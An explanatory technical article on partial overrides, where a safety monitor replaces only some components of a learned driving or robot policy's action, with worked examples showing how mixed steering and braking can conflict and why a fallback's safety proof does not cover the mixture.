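# Partial overrides: dividing control between a safety monitor and a learned policy

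## Learned policies, safety monitors and shared control

A partial override happens when a safety mechanism replaces some parts of a machine's chosen action and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a car's driving software steers left around a stopped truck while holding its speed. A separate safety mechanism detects that the speed is too high and brakes, but leaves the steering alone. The car then brakes and swerves at once, a combination that neither program selected. This can happen in any machine that controls several quantities together, including aircraft and robot arms. The combined action may be dangerous even though both programs had sensible plans. Software that learns to drive under such a mechanism may also come to depend on it or exploit it.

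### The car and its policy

The *state* of a self-driving car is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position, speed and heading, the movements of other road users, and the grip of the road. The driving software receives only an *observation* of that state, such as camera images and radar readings. A cyclist hidden behind a parked van is part of the state but is missing from the observation. An *action* is what the software sends to the controls. In this example, it is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration (negative acceleration means braking). Each number is an *action component*. A *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. A learned policy is trained on data, whereas older driving software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand.

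*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the industry's move from pipelines with separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control to single neural networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering angles and acceleration commands. Tesla made that change in 2024, with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Other learned drivers, including the carmaker Rivian's, output a *trajectory*, which specifies the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds and when. Another controller then works out the steering and acceleration. A safety mechanism can easily override one command and keep the other when they arrive as separate numbers, whereas a trajectory ties steering and speed together.

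### How a policy learns

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy improves by trial and error. Each action earns a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened, and training adjusts the policy to raise its expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the expected return from a starting state $s$ as

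$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big], \qquad s_0 = s$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Say that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that a car earns 1 for every step it moves forward, and that a crash costs 100. A car that drives on for ten steps and then crashes collects about 6.5 for its progress and loses about 34.9 for the crash, a return of roughly −28. Stopping and earning nothing is better. Many methods also train a *critic*, a second network that estimates the return to expect from a given action, and then shift the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly.

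The experience can come from the policy's own actions or from recorded ones. Learning from its own actions exposes a policy to the consequences of its mistakes, which is informative but dangerous on a real road. Recorded actions, from human drivers or earlier versions of the software, are easy and safe to reuse. But a log of careful driving contains no evidence about what follows a hard swerve at speed, so any estimate of that action's value is partly a guess. Companies mix the two. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes an inner loop, which trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties, and an outer loop, in which software flags poor driving in records of real trips and Waymo generates better alternatives as new training data.

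*Imitation learning*, also called behavior cloning, needs no reward. The policy learns to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as the usual first stage for large driving models, followed by reinforcement learning to improve behavior in rare and dangerous situations.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a well-known weakness of imitators, which is that they train on states reached by the expert's driving but on the road meet states reached by their own. A good human driver rarely drifts to the edge of the lane, so the training data contain few examples of getting back from there. A small steering error then takes the imitator *out of distribution*, into situations unlike those in its training data, where it is more likely to err again.

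A policy that errs on one step in 1,000 in familiar situations makes 0.1 errors on average over 100 steps. But if a single error puts the car in a situation so unfamiliar that the policy errs on every later step, a first error at step 1 means 100 errors in total, one at step 2 means 99, and so on, each with a chance of about 0.001. The expected total is then about 5, fifty times as many, and doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples it. Real policies often recover, so this is a worst case. The survey lists several remedies, most of which add examples of recovery to the training data, for instance by nudging the car off course on purpose. A safety mechanism that brakes suddenly can also push the car into states the policy has never encountered, even if the policy's steering is free of errors.

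A *diffusion policy* is a learned policy that starts from random numbers and refines them, over several steps, into an action or trajectory that fits the observation. Different random starts can yield different sensible plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that learns only a single best guess may average the two and head for the obstacle. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA generates trajectories with a diffusion-based component, and that the whole system takes 99 milliseconds. An *action chunk* is a short run of future actions that a policy outputs at once, and the machine carries out several of them before running the policy again. If something changes the first action, the later ones are still based on the first going ahead as planned.

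### What a monitor consists of

A *monitor*, which other writers call a safety filter, a shield or run-time assurance, sits between a controller and the machine. It receives a *proposed action* and passes on an *executed action*. It is designed first to keep the machine safe, and second to stay as close to the proposal as safety allows. The design works the same way whether the controller is a person or a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with a rescue from May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which had been on the jets for less than two years, then detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the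 aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Cao and colleagues break a typical monitor into three parts: a measure of danger, a *fallback* and a rule for intervening. The measure, $\Delta$, gives a single number, the safety margin, for the current state and usually the proposed action. The fallback, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, is a controller designed to keep the machine out of trouble. The rule decides between them, and most monitors use a simple switch:

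$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(s, a) > \Delta_{\min} \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the car, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. At 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 meters per second every second, stopping takes 25 meters. If the obstacle is 30 meters away, the margin is 5 meters, and a monitor with a threshold of 2 meters does nothing. Two tenths of a second later, the car has traveled 4 meters and the margin has fallen to 1 meter, so the monitor brakes.

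The measure has to look ahead because an accident can be unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can save. They therefore separate the states that break no rule at present from the *safe set*, the smaller group of states from which a given controller can keep the rules forever. A proof that the machine stays in the safe set depends on the accuracy of the model it uses. If a wet road makes the brakes work half as well, a car that normally stops in 25 meters needs 50, and a monitor that still assumes 25 will act too late.

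The design's main attraction is that the monitor can be much simpler than the policy it checks. Engineers can verify the monitor on its own and needn't repeat the work each time the policy changes. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that a monitor can hide a planner's weaknesses. An overly cautious monitor can leave a car stopped in traffic, and emergency braking that triggers too often makes rear-end collisions more likely. The survey also says that most published work on end-to-end driving backs its safety claims with test results and offers no formal guarantee.

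The switch in the formula applies to the whole action, so steering and acceleration both come from the policy or both come from the fallback. The margin is one number for the whole situation and doesn't show which component caused the danger, so a monitor that replaces only some components needs another rule for choosing them. Another common design, called *projection*, uses the permitted action closest to the proposal. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places a guard of this kind between a finished driving policy and the car's controls. The guard steps in only when a command breaks any of five safety rules that apply at the moment, and it then substitutes the closest command that satisfies them all. The number of components that change depends on the rules, and a rule that limits only acceleration can leave the policy's steering unchanged.

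### Driver assistance and SAE Level 2

Cars had separate automated systems for speed and steering well before learned policies could drive them. *Adaptive cruise control* holds a speed the driver sets, and slows the car to keep a chosen gap when its sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead. *Lane centering* steers the car with small, continuous corrections to follow the lane markings. In many cars the driver can use one without the other.

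*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), for systems that do part or all of the driving "on a sustained basis". At Level 1, a system controls either speed or steering. At Level 2, it continuously controls both under certain conditions, according to the magazine SAE Update (2022). The person in the driver's seat is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Under SAE's chart, which SAE Update reprints, that person must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. The chart puts automatic emergency braking at Level 0 because it gives only momentary help. A car's level is therefore a poor guide to overrides, because even a Level 0 car can overrule its driver's choice of speed.

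Two controllers can take turns or act at the same time. When a driver presses the brake and the automation switches off, control passes from one to the other. A driver who steers while cruise control manages the speed is sharing control, with each responsible for a different component. They can also share control of a single component. NVIDIA's assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA offers what the company calls "cooperative steering", and a Quartz reporter who rode in the car describes a driver nudging the system's decisions without switching it off.

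A partial override begins abruptly, like a handover, but leaves two controllers acting at once, as in shared control. A human driver in that position can easily lose track of which functions the car is handling, a problem known as mode confusion.

### Learned drivers with a separate checker

Waymo and NVIDIA both pair a learned driver with a separate layer that checks it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls an independent onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for driving at scale without a human. The layer checks every trajectory the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems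 do not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favor Waymo because of its long head start.

Waymo describes the layer itself as "AI-based", drawing on techniques such as reinforcement learning. That weakens the usual argument for monitors, since a checker with learned parts is harder to verify than a short list of rules. Waymo clearly explains what the layer checks but does not specify what happens after a rejection. The car might follow another of the learned driver's trajectories, switch to a separate fallback, or keep the planned path and slow down. Only the last option would keep part of the original plan.

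NVIDIA's system for the CLA runs an end-to-end network for the core driving alongside a classical safety stack of conventional, hand-designed software. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, writes that the second stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, an evaluator tracks confidence in real time and switches to the classical stack when confidence drops. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) is consistent with their account, showing that either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" goes on to control the car. This suggests that the system exchanges whole plans, which would make each intervention a full takeover, but a diagram's labels are weak evidence of how a production car behaves.

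The classical side also includes functions that act on a single component. In a June 2026 description of its safety software for robotaxis, NVIDIA lists automatic emergency braking among the rule-based guardrails that can accompany an end-to-end model. NVIDIA does not explain what happens to the steering during braking, but if the model keeps steering, every emergency stop is a partial override.

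## What makes an override partial

To define a partial override exactly, write $a_i$ for the value the policy proposes for component $i$ of an action, $f_i$ for the fallback's value and $u_i$ for the value the machine carries out. A monitor that works component by component then executes

$$u_i = m_i f_i + (1 - m_i)\,a_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

The list $m$ is the *mask*. An entry of 1 selects the fallback's value, and an entry of 0 keeps the policy's. Suppose the policy proposes steering 1 (slightly left) and acceleration 2, written (1, 2), and the fallback is to go straight and brake, written (0, −4). The mask (0, 1) keeps the steering and replaces the acceleration, so the car executes (1, −4). The mask (1, 0) gives (0, 2), so the car straightens its wheels and speeds up.

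A mask of all zeros means no intervention, a mask of all ones means a full takeover, and any other mask is a partial override. The number of possible partial masks grows from two with two components to more than 500 million for a robot with 29 joints.

The definition works only if the fallback is chosen independently of the executed action. Otherwise any action would fit the formula, because one could call the executed action the fallback and set every mask entry to 1. The executed action also doesn't always reveal the mask. If both controllers output a steering value of 1, the car steers the same way whichever is in control. A useful log of overrides therefore records the mask as well as the actions.

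### Full takeover and the Simplex switch

The classic design for full takeover is the *Simplex architecture*, which switches between a policy and a backup controller, so all the entries in the mask change together. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of deciding when to switch. Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup controller as the machine runs and check that it would still succeed.

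*Model predictive shielding* uses simulation to check the learned policy's next step. According to *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy stays in control only while that step leads to a *recoverable* state, one from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. The guarantee assumes that the backup controls the whole action, including steering, once it takes over.

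A switch can also flip back and forth as the machine operates near the limit. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter*, and warn that it can wear out actuators and give passengers a rough ride. One remedy is to *latch* the switch, so that the backup keeps control until some release condition is met. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system continues its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. In a partial override, each component could have its own latch. In a car, the backup might keep braking until the car stops but return the steering to the policy after a second.

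Hobbs and colleagues suggest judging how intrusive a monitor is by how often it acts, how much it changes the control signal, when it steps in and how large a safe set it leaves. None of these measures shows which components of the signal changed. A monitor that never changes the steering could get the same score as one that often does.

### Blending and action masking

In a partial override, each component of the action comes entirely from one controller, so each entry of $m$ is 0 or 1. If the entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the result is blending. With both entries at 0.5, the car in the example executes (0.5, −1), values that neither controller chose. The blended action can be worse than either original, as when a policy averages two ways around an obstacle.

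Cao and colleagues describe most existing safety filters as binary, whether they replace an action or project it, because they either leave the action alone or correct it in full. A partial override is also binary about when it acts, but it makes a separate choice for each component of the action.

*Action masking*, a reinforcement learning technique with a confusingly similar name, lets the policy choose only from actions that a safety check has already approved. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) treats it as one of three main ways to guarantee safety, along with replacement and projection. Suppose a policy would go left with probability 0.5, straight with 0.3 and right with 0.2, and going left is unsafe. Masking removes that option and rescales the others, so the policy goes straight with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4. The policy never proposes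 an unsafe action, so the monitor never has to override it.

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the policy's whole range to fit inside the safe range. If steering normally runs from −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.5 to 0.5, a choice of 0.8 becomes 0.4. A choice of 0.2 becomes 0.1, even though it was already safe and a partial override would have left it unchanged.

### Projection and its weights

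Projection needs no separate fallback. It searches the set of allowed actions, $\mathcal{U}$, for the one closest to the proposal:

$$u = \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_i w_i (v_i - a_i)^2$$

The weights $w_i$ set how much it costs to change each component. In plain projection they are all 1.

Suppose the safety constraint is that steering plus twice the acceleration must be at most 3, a crude model of how a car's tires share limited grip between turning and changing speed. The proposal (1, 2) scores 1 + 4 = 5, which is 2 over the limit. The shortest way back to the limit is to reduce steering by 1 unit for every 2 units of acceleration. Reducing them by the full 1 and 2 units would lower the score by 1 + 4 = 5, so two fifths of that reduction is enough. Steering falls by 0.4 and acceleration by 0.8, giving (0.6, 1.2). Both components have changed, so this isn't a partial override.

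Now let changing the steering cost $w$ times as much as changing the acceleration. The same calculation gives

$$u = \left(1 - \frac{2}{4w + 1},\; 2 - \frac{4w}{4w + 1}\right)$$

With $w = 100$, the result is about (0.995, 1.002), and nearly all of the correction falls on the acceleration. As $w$ grows without limit, the result approaches (1, 1). In that limit, the steering is exactly what the policy proposed, and the projection is a partial override. If changing the steering carries no penalty, the result is (−1, 2), which is also a partial override but keeps the policy's acceleration and turns the car the other way.

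Putting a very large weight on steering changes is still different from forbidding them. Suppose the policy proposes (6, 2) and the car can't brake harder than −1. If the steering must stay at 6, no available acceleration satisfies the constraint. A projection with a weight of 100 would brake as hard as possible and reduce the steering to 5. A monitor that may change only some components can therefore have no safe action available even when the car does. All filters that hold the steering fixed face this risk.

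Unweighted projection can also produce a partial override. If the second component of an action is acceleration, and the only rule is that acceleration must be at most 1, the closest allowed action to (1, 2) is (1, 1). When each component has its own limit, projection changes only the components that exceed their limits. It spreads a correction over several components only when a constraint links them.

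### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Whether an override is partial depends on how one describes the action. Consider a small robot that steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. The policy sets the left wheel to 1 and the right wheel to 3. The robot's forward speed is the average, 2, and its turn, measured as right minus left, is also 2. A monitor then stops the forward motion but keeps the turn. The wheel speeds must now average 0 and still differ by 2, so the left wheel runs at −1 and the right at 1. This override is partial if the action is described by forward speed and turn, but not if it is described by wheel speeds, because the monitor changed both of them.

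Overriding only one of the two wheel commands can also change both the forward speed and the turn. If the monitor stops the right wheel and leaves the left at 1, the forward speed drops from 2 to 0.5 and the turn goes from 2 to −1, so the robot turns the opposite way.

The natural coordinates for a learned policy are the numbers it outputs, because the monitor keeps or replaces those numbers. Other coordinates can be more informative. For example, if the policy outputs a trajectory and the monitor slows the car along the same path, nearly every future position changes. If the trajectory is instead described as a path plus a speed, the monitor has changed only the speed.

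The result of a projection also depends on the units used. Measuring steering in units one tenth as large makes the number for every steering change ten times bigger and its square 100 times bigger, which has the same effect as raising the steering weight from 1 to 100. The choice of units therefore sets the relative importance of the components even in a projection that weights them all equally.

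### Stick pushers and speed limiters

Some airplanes have a *stick pusher*, a device that prevents stalls. A wing stalls, losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. When that angle reaches a preset value, the device pushes the control column forward, which moves the elevator on the tail and lowers the nose. It stops pushing once the angle falls far enough. The pilot still controls the roll, the rudder and the engines, so this is a partial override with a human in place of the policy.

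The case is less clear in airplanes where the pilot can overpower the pusher. The elevator's position then depends on both the pilot's pull and the device's push on the column, which is closer to blending. An override can also change the effect of a command it doesn't replace. When the pusher lowers the nose, for example, the airplane gains speed even if engine power stays the same.

The F-16 system may be a partial override, although Hobbs and colleagues use it as an example of a Simplex design, which suggests a full takeover. If the engine stays at the power the pilot last set while the aircraft rolls and pulls up, the system has overridden only some of the controls.

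A speed limiter on a car caps the speed and leaves the steering alone. Speed is part of the car's state, so the limiter has to control it through the acceleration. At 29 meters per second, with a limit of 30 and half a second until the next command, the most it can allow is 2 meters per second squared. It reduces a request for 3 to 2 and leaves requests for 1 or for hard braking unchanged. The limiter is therefore both a partial override and a projection, because it changes only the acceleration and replaces an excessive request with the nearest allowed value.

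Whether an override is partial also depends on which controller's action we consider. Adaptive cruise control sets only the car's acceleration, so its action has a single component. Any override of it is a full takeover, even though the driver keeps steering.

### Shields for teams of agents

Several agents working together can be treated as one system whose action lists every agent's move. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a shield that checks this joint action and, when it is unsafe, changes as few agents' moves as possible. In their example, a blue agent stands directly to the left of an orange agent in a corridor. Blue chooses to stay and orange chooses to move left, which would cause a collision. The shield changes (stay, left) to (stay, stay) and gives orange a penalty. This is a partial override of the team's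 action, with mask (0, 1), but a full takeover of orange's action, which is a single move.

Minimizing the number of changed agents concentrates a correction on a few components, while plain projection, which minimizes distance, tends to spread it over many. But two corrections can tie for the fewest changes. Blue could also have moved left to make room, and (left, left) changes only one agent's move too, so the rule doesn't settle which agent should give way.

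ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the shield with pairs of agents on four grid maps. It prevented every collision, and on three of the maps the agents also earned more reward and needed fewer steps than with the same learning algorithm and no shield. But the computation needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on these maps they could not build one for more than two. They therefore introduced *factored* shields, each of which covers one region of the map and the agents in it. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. In two tests with four agents, learning without a shield led to about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes, and factored shields cut both figures to zero. In the test with more collisions, though, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones.

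The algorithm in *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) is the closest match to the mask formula. It uses a list of zeros and ones to assign each robot either its learned policy or a backup, which in the experiments brakes as hard as possible. The algorithm starts with every robot on its learned policy and simulates what would happen next. Any robot that could no longer recover switches to its backup, and the algorithm then checks the new combination. The repeated check is needed because one robot's emergency stop can endanger another. In one example with three robots, the middle robot brakes to avoid an obstacle and blocks the robot on its right, which must brake too, while the robot on the left carries on. If the search gets stuck, every robot switches to its backup.

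Zhang, Bastani and Kumar compared a shield that switches only some robots with one that switches the whole team whenever any robot is in danger. Over 500 simulated episodes per setting, both kept every robot safe. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policies alone were safe less than half the time. The robots reached their goals far more often when the shield switched only some of them, often by a factor of about ten. This is good evidence that partial overrides can preserve useful behavior, but the robots were separate and affected each other mainly by colliding, whereas a car's steering and brakes act on the same body all the time.

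### The limits of minimal correction

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that the safe action closest to the policy's proposal need not be the best safe action. Projection and the rule of changing as few agents as possible both assume that a smaller correction is better. In the earlier example, suppose the expected return falls by 100 times the square of any change in steering, but only by the square of any change in acceleration. Plain projection gives (0.6, 1.2), which lowers the expected return by 16.64. The partial override (1, 1) is slightly farther from the proposal, at a distance of 1 instead of 0.89, but lowers the expected return by only 1.

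Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the best estimated value. That can be slow, because the calculation may have many local optima. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, propose a faster method that keeps projection but takes its weights from the critic, the network that estimates returns. A component of the action gets a large weight if changing it sharply lowers the estimated return. In the example, this gives steering a weight of 100 and lowers the cost to 0.998, just below that of the partial override. The weights can't make the result unsafe, since the projection still considers only allowed actions.

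If the estimated return has exactly the bowl shape of the example, Lin and Xu's method finds the best safe action. For other shapes, they prove that it does at least as well as plain projection when the correction is large and the curvature is strong and fairly constant. In their simulations of a quadrotor drone, the method lost less value than plain projection. These results all depend on the critic being accurate for actions near the safety limit, where it may have little data.

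Making the smallest correction now can also lead to larger ones later, so leaving a safe command alone isn't always the least intrusive choice. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how much correction each state would eventually require, and added its predictions to a standard minimal filter. In one simulated drone flight, the standard filter left the first command alone because it was safe, while the new filter immediately made a small correction. Over the whole flight, the new filter made 57% less correction in total, measured as the sum of squared changes, and kept the drone at least 22 centimeters from the obstacles instead of 6. Across 100 test flights, the average total fell by about half. All the flights used the same two obstacles and a simplified model of the drone, so the size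 of the gain may not carry over to other settings.

Projection also leaves little room for error because, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, it moves every unsafe action to the boundary of the allowed set. The corrected action (0.6, 1.2) scores exactly 3, so it is unsafe if the true limit is 2.9. In their experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions outright worked best on average across five learning algorithms, even though a replacement need not resemble the proposal. Those tasks are simple, but the result is evidence against the idea that staying close to the proposal is always best.

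Sudden braking can push an imitation-trained policy out of distribution, and so can even the smallest corrections. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem in robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Such a robot may stay safe but fail at its task.

When no action is safe, projection has no solution. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) list this as a weakness of minimal correction, along with its neglect of long-term return and the amount of computation it needs for machines with many joints. They trained a filter that instead approaches the least harmful action when harm is unavoidable. In their tests, a humanoid robot that received a light push kept its balance and stayed clear of a person nearby. After a hard push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. That response required a large, coordinated change to the robot's movements,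 which a rule favoring small changes would discourage.

Some of these drawbacks disappear if the policy learns with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a *perfect* filter as one that always produces a safe action and intervenes only when the proposed action would leave the largest possible safe set. Zhang, Singh and colleagues cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, the best return a policy can achieve through such a filter equals the best return of any safe policy. The policy can learn to propose the best safe action itself, which the filter lets through, so how the filter corrects bad proposals no longer limits what the policy can achieve. In principle, a partial override would then work as well as a projection, provided that every mixed action it produces is safe, which the mask formula does not ensure.

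## When kept and replaced components conflict

An *inconsistent combined action* is a mixture of kept and replaced components that is unsafe or pointless even though each source action made sense as a whole. Some exceed the machine's physical limits. Others are easy to carry out but combine parts of different plans, like moving into a faster lane while braking. A monitor can detect a physical conflict by checking the action against the machine's limits, but it has to predict the next few seconds, including what other road users will do, to detect a conflict between plans.

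### Sharing the tires' grip

The *friction circle* models a car's limited grip more realistically than the linear limit in the projection example. In this model, the tires can supply a fixed total acceleration in any direction. If $y$ is the sideways acceleration that the steering produces and $b$ is the braking, both in meters per second squared, then

$$\sqrt{y^2 + b^2} \le 7.85$$

The limit here is 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, which is plausible for a dry road.

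Suppose an obstacle appears ahead. The policy swerves around it with a sideways acceleration of 6 and light braking of 1, for a combined acceleration of $\sqrt{36 + 1} \approx 6.1$. The monitor's fallback is to brake at 7 in a straight line. The tires can deliver either one. But if the monitor keeps the policy's steering and substitutes its own braking, the combined acceleration is $\sqrt{36 + 49} \approx 9.2$, about 17% more than the tires can deliver.

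If the front tires slide, the car turns too wide, toward the obstacle it was steering around. If the rear tires slide, it may spin. Anti-lock brakes make both less likely by easing the brakes until the wheels turn freely again, but the car then brakes less hard than the monitor commanded.

When the swerve uses 6, the tires can add at most $\sqrt{7.85^2 - 6^2} \approx 5.1$ of braking. From 20 meters per second, a car braking at 7 stops in 28.6 meters, while one braking at a steady 5.1 needs 39.5. The actual difference is smaller because, with the wheels at a fixed angle, the sideways grip the car needs falls with the square of its speed. By 15.4 meters per second, less than a second into the stop, the full braking of 7 is available again. If the brakes always used all the remaining grip, up to 7, the car would travel 30.3 meters along its curve before stopping, less than 2 meters farther than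 in the straight stop.

The vehicle would also end up nearly 7 meters to one side, about two lanes over. The policy chose that steering angle for a short swerve at speed, and would have to straighten the wheels at the right moment to avoid leaving the road. So a monitor that keeps the policy's steering can disrupt the planned maneuver, even if it respects the friction limit.

### A lane change at the wrong speed

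Plans can conflict even when the tires have grip to spare. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second, 30 meters behind a truck traveling at 15. A second car is 20 meters behind the first in the next lane, traveling at a steady 25. The policy's plan is to change lanes over 3 seconds while accelerating at 2 meters per second squared. The monitor checks only the distance to the truck, and its fallback is to stay in the lane and brake at 2 meters per second squared.

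If the car changes lanes with acceleration $a$, the gap to the faster car after $t$ seconds is

$$g(t) = 20 - 5t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

The $5t$ appears because the other car starts out 5 meters per second faster. With the policy's acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, the gap after 3 seconds is 20 − 15 + 9 = 14 meters. By then the policy's car is doing 26 meters per second and pulling away. If the monitor keeps the steering but replaces the acceleration with braking at 2 meters per second squared, the gap comes to 20 − 15 − 9 = −4 meters. The negative gap means the cars have already collided. The collision happens after about 2.6 seconds, with the other car closing at about 10 meters per second.

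Both whole plans are safe, and both mixtures end in a collision:

| | Accelerate at 2 | Brake at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Change lanes** | Safe, 14 meters ahead of the faster car | Faster car hits from behind after 2.6 seconds |
| **Stay in lane** | Car hits the truck after 3.5 seconds | Safe, about 24 meters behind the truck |

Checking the friction circle would not reveal this. A smooth lane change of 3.5 meters in 3 seconds needs a sideways acceleration of at most about 2.4 meters per second squared. Adding the braking brings the total to about 3.2, less than half of what the tires can supply. The example assumes that the other driver never reacts. A driver who brakes promptly could prevent the collision, but the monitor has no control over that driver.

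The mixture also makes both original plans unsafe well before the collision. After 1.5 seconds of mixed control, the car is halfway into the next lane at 17 meters per second, with the faster car 10 meters behind. If the monitor now takes over the steering too, straightens the wheels and keeps braking, the two cars collide about 1.1 seconds later. If the monitor instead returns full control to the policy, which accelerates at 2 meters per second squared again, they collide about 1.6 seconds later. The car could still escape by accelerating at more than 3.1 meters per second squared, or perhaps by swerving back, but neither plan includes those moves.

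### Why the fallback's safety proof does not carry over

Engineers often justify a monitor with a *safety certificate*, a proof that a given action or controller keeps the system within a safe set. It is tempting to assume that a monitor with a certified fallback is safe whenever it uses that fallback, even for only some components. To see where this goes wrong, let $S$ be the safe set and let $F(s, u)$ be the state that follows when the machine carries out action $u$ in state $s$. With two components, the reasoning runs as follows:

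1. The certificate establishes that if $s$ is in $S$, then $F(s, (f_1, f_2))$ is in $S$ as well, where $(f_1, f_2)$ is the whole fallback action.
2. The machine can therefore repeat the fallback indefinitely and never leave $S$.
3. A partial override that keeps the first component carries out $(a_1, f_2)$, where $a_1$ comes from the policy.
4. Unless $a_1$ happens to equal $f_1$, this is a different action, and step 1 says nothing about where it leads.
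5. The next state may therefore lie outside $S$, where the certificate no longer guarantees that even the full fallback will work.

Closing the gap would require proving that $F(s, (a_1, f_2))$ is in $S$ for every value of $a_1$ that the monitor might keep. This is a much stronger claim than step 1, because the monitor's braking must be safe with any steering the policy could choose, including steering that makes sense only at another speed.

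Many mixtures are harmless, such as braking gently through a shallow bend, but the argument shows that a manufacturer can't cite the fallback's certificate as evidence that they are safe. A filter can certify the mixture itself before executing it, which requires a new proof.

Checking that the policy's proposal is also safe doesn't help, since in the lane-change example both source actions are safe and both mixtures crash. It also isn't enough for the set of allowed actions to be *convex*, which means that every action on the straight line between two allowed actions is also allowed. The friction circle is convex, and the point halfway between the policy's (6, 1) and the monitor's (0, 7) is (3, 4), which needs a total of only 5. But a partial override takes one component from each action. If the two actions are opposite corners of a rectangle, the mixtures are the other two corners, (6,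 7) and (0, 1). The first exceeds the tires' grip, and the second is well within it but sends the car straight at the obstacle with hardly any braking.

### Independent limits and what they cost

Kept and replaced components don't conflict when the safe actions in a state form a *product set*, meaning that each component has its own limits and an action is safe exactly when every component is within them. For example, if the steering may be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 and the acceleration anything up to 1, the permitted steering doesn't depend on the acceleration. A monitor can then combine any safe acceleration from the fallback with any safe steering from the policy.

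Any value the monitor keeps from the policy's proposed action must be within that value's own limit, but the proposed action as a whole need not be safe. If the policy proposes steering of 0.8 and acceleration of 2, and the monitor corrects only the acceleration, the car executes (0.8, 1), which is still unsafe because the steering exceeds its limit. If the policy instead proposes (0.3, 2), replacing the acceleration is enough to make the action safe.

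A product set is also the only kind of safe set in which mixing any two safe actions always gives a safe action. If every such mixture is safe, then any steering value from one safe action can be combined with any acceleration from another, which is the definition of a product set. A monitor can still be safe without a product set if every pair it encounters happens to mix safely, but its safety then depends on what the policy proposes.

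Real limits are seldom independent, so engineers who want this guarantee have to shrink the allowed set until it becomes a product. For the friction circle, that means drawing a rectangle inside the circle and forbidding everything outside it. If the circle has radius $r$, the largest such rectangle is a square with sides of $r\sqrt{2}$. It keeps a fraction

$$\frac{2r^2}{\pi r^2} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 64\%$$

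of the circle's area. With a radius of 7.85, the limit becomes about 5.55 in each direction.

The square keeps 64% of the area but excludes the extreme actions that emergencies call for, including both the policy's swerve at 6 and the monitor's stop at 7. The hardest straight-line braking drops from 7.85 to 5.55, and the shortest stopping distance from 20 meters per second grows from 25.5 to 36 meters. A narrower rectangle could preserve braking of up to 7, but it would limit sideways acceleration to about 3.5 and keep only 51% of the area.

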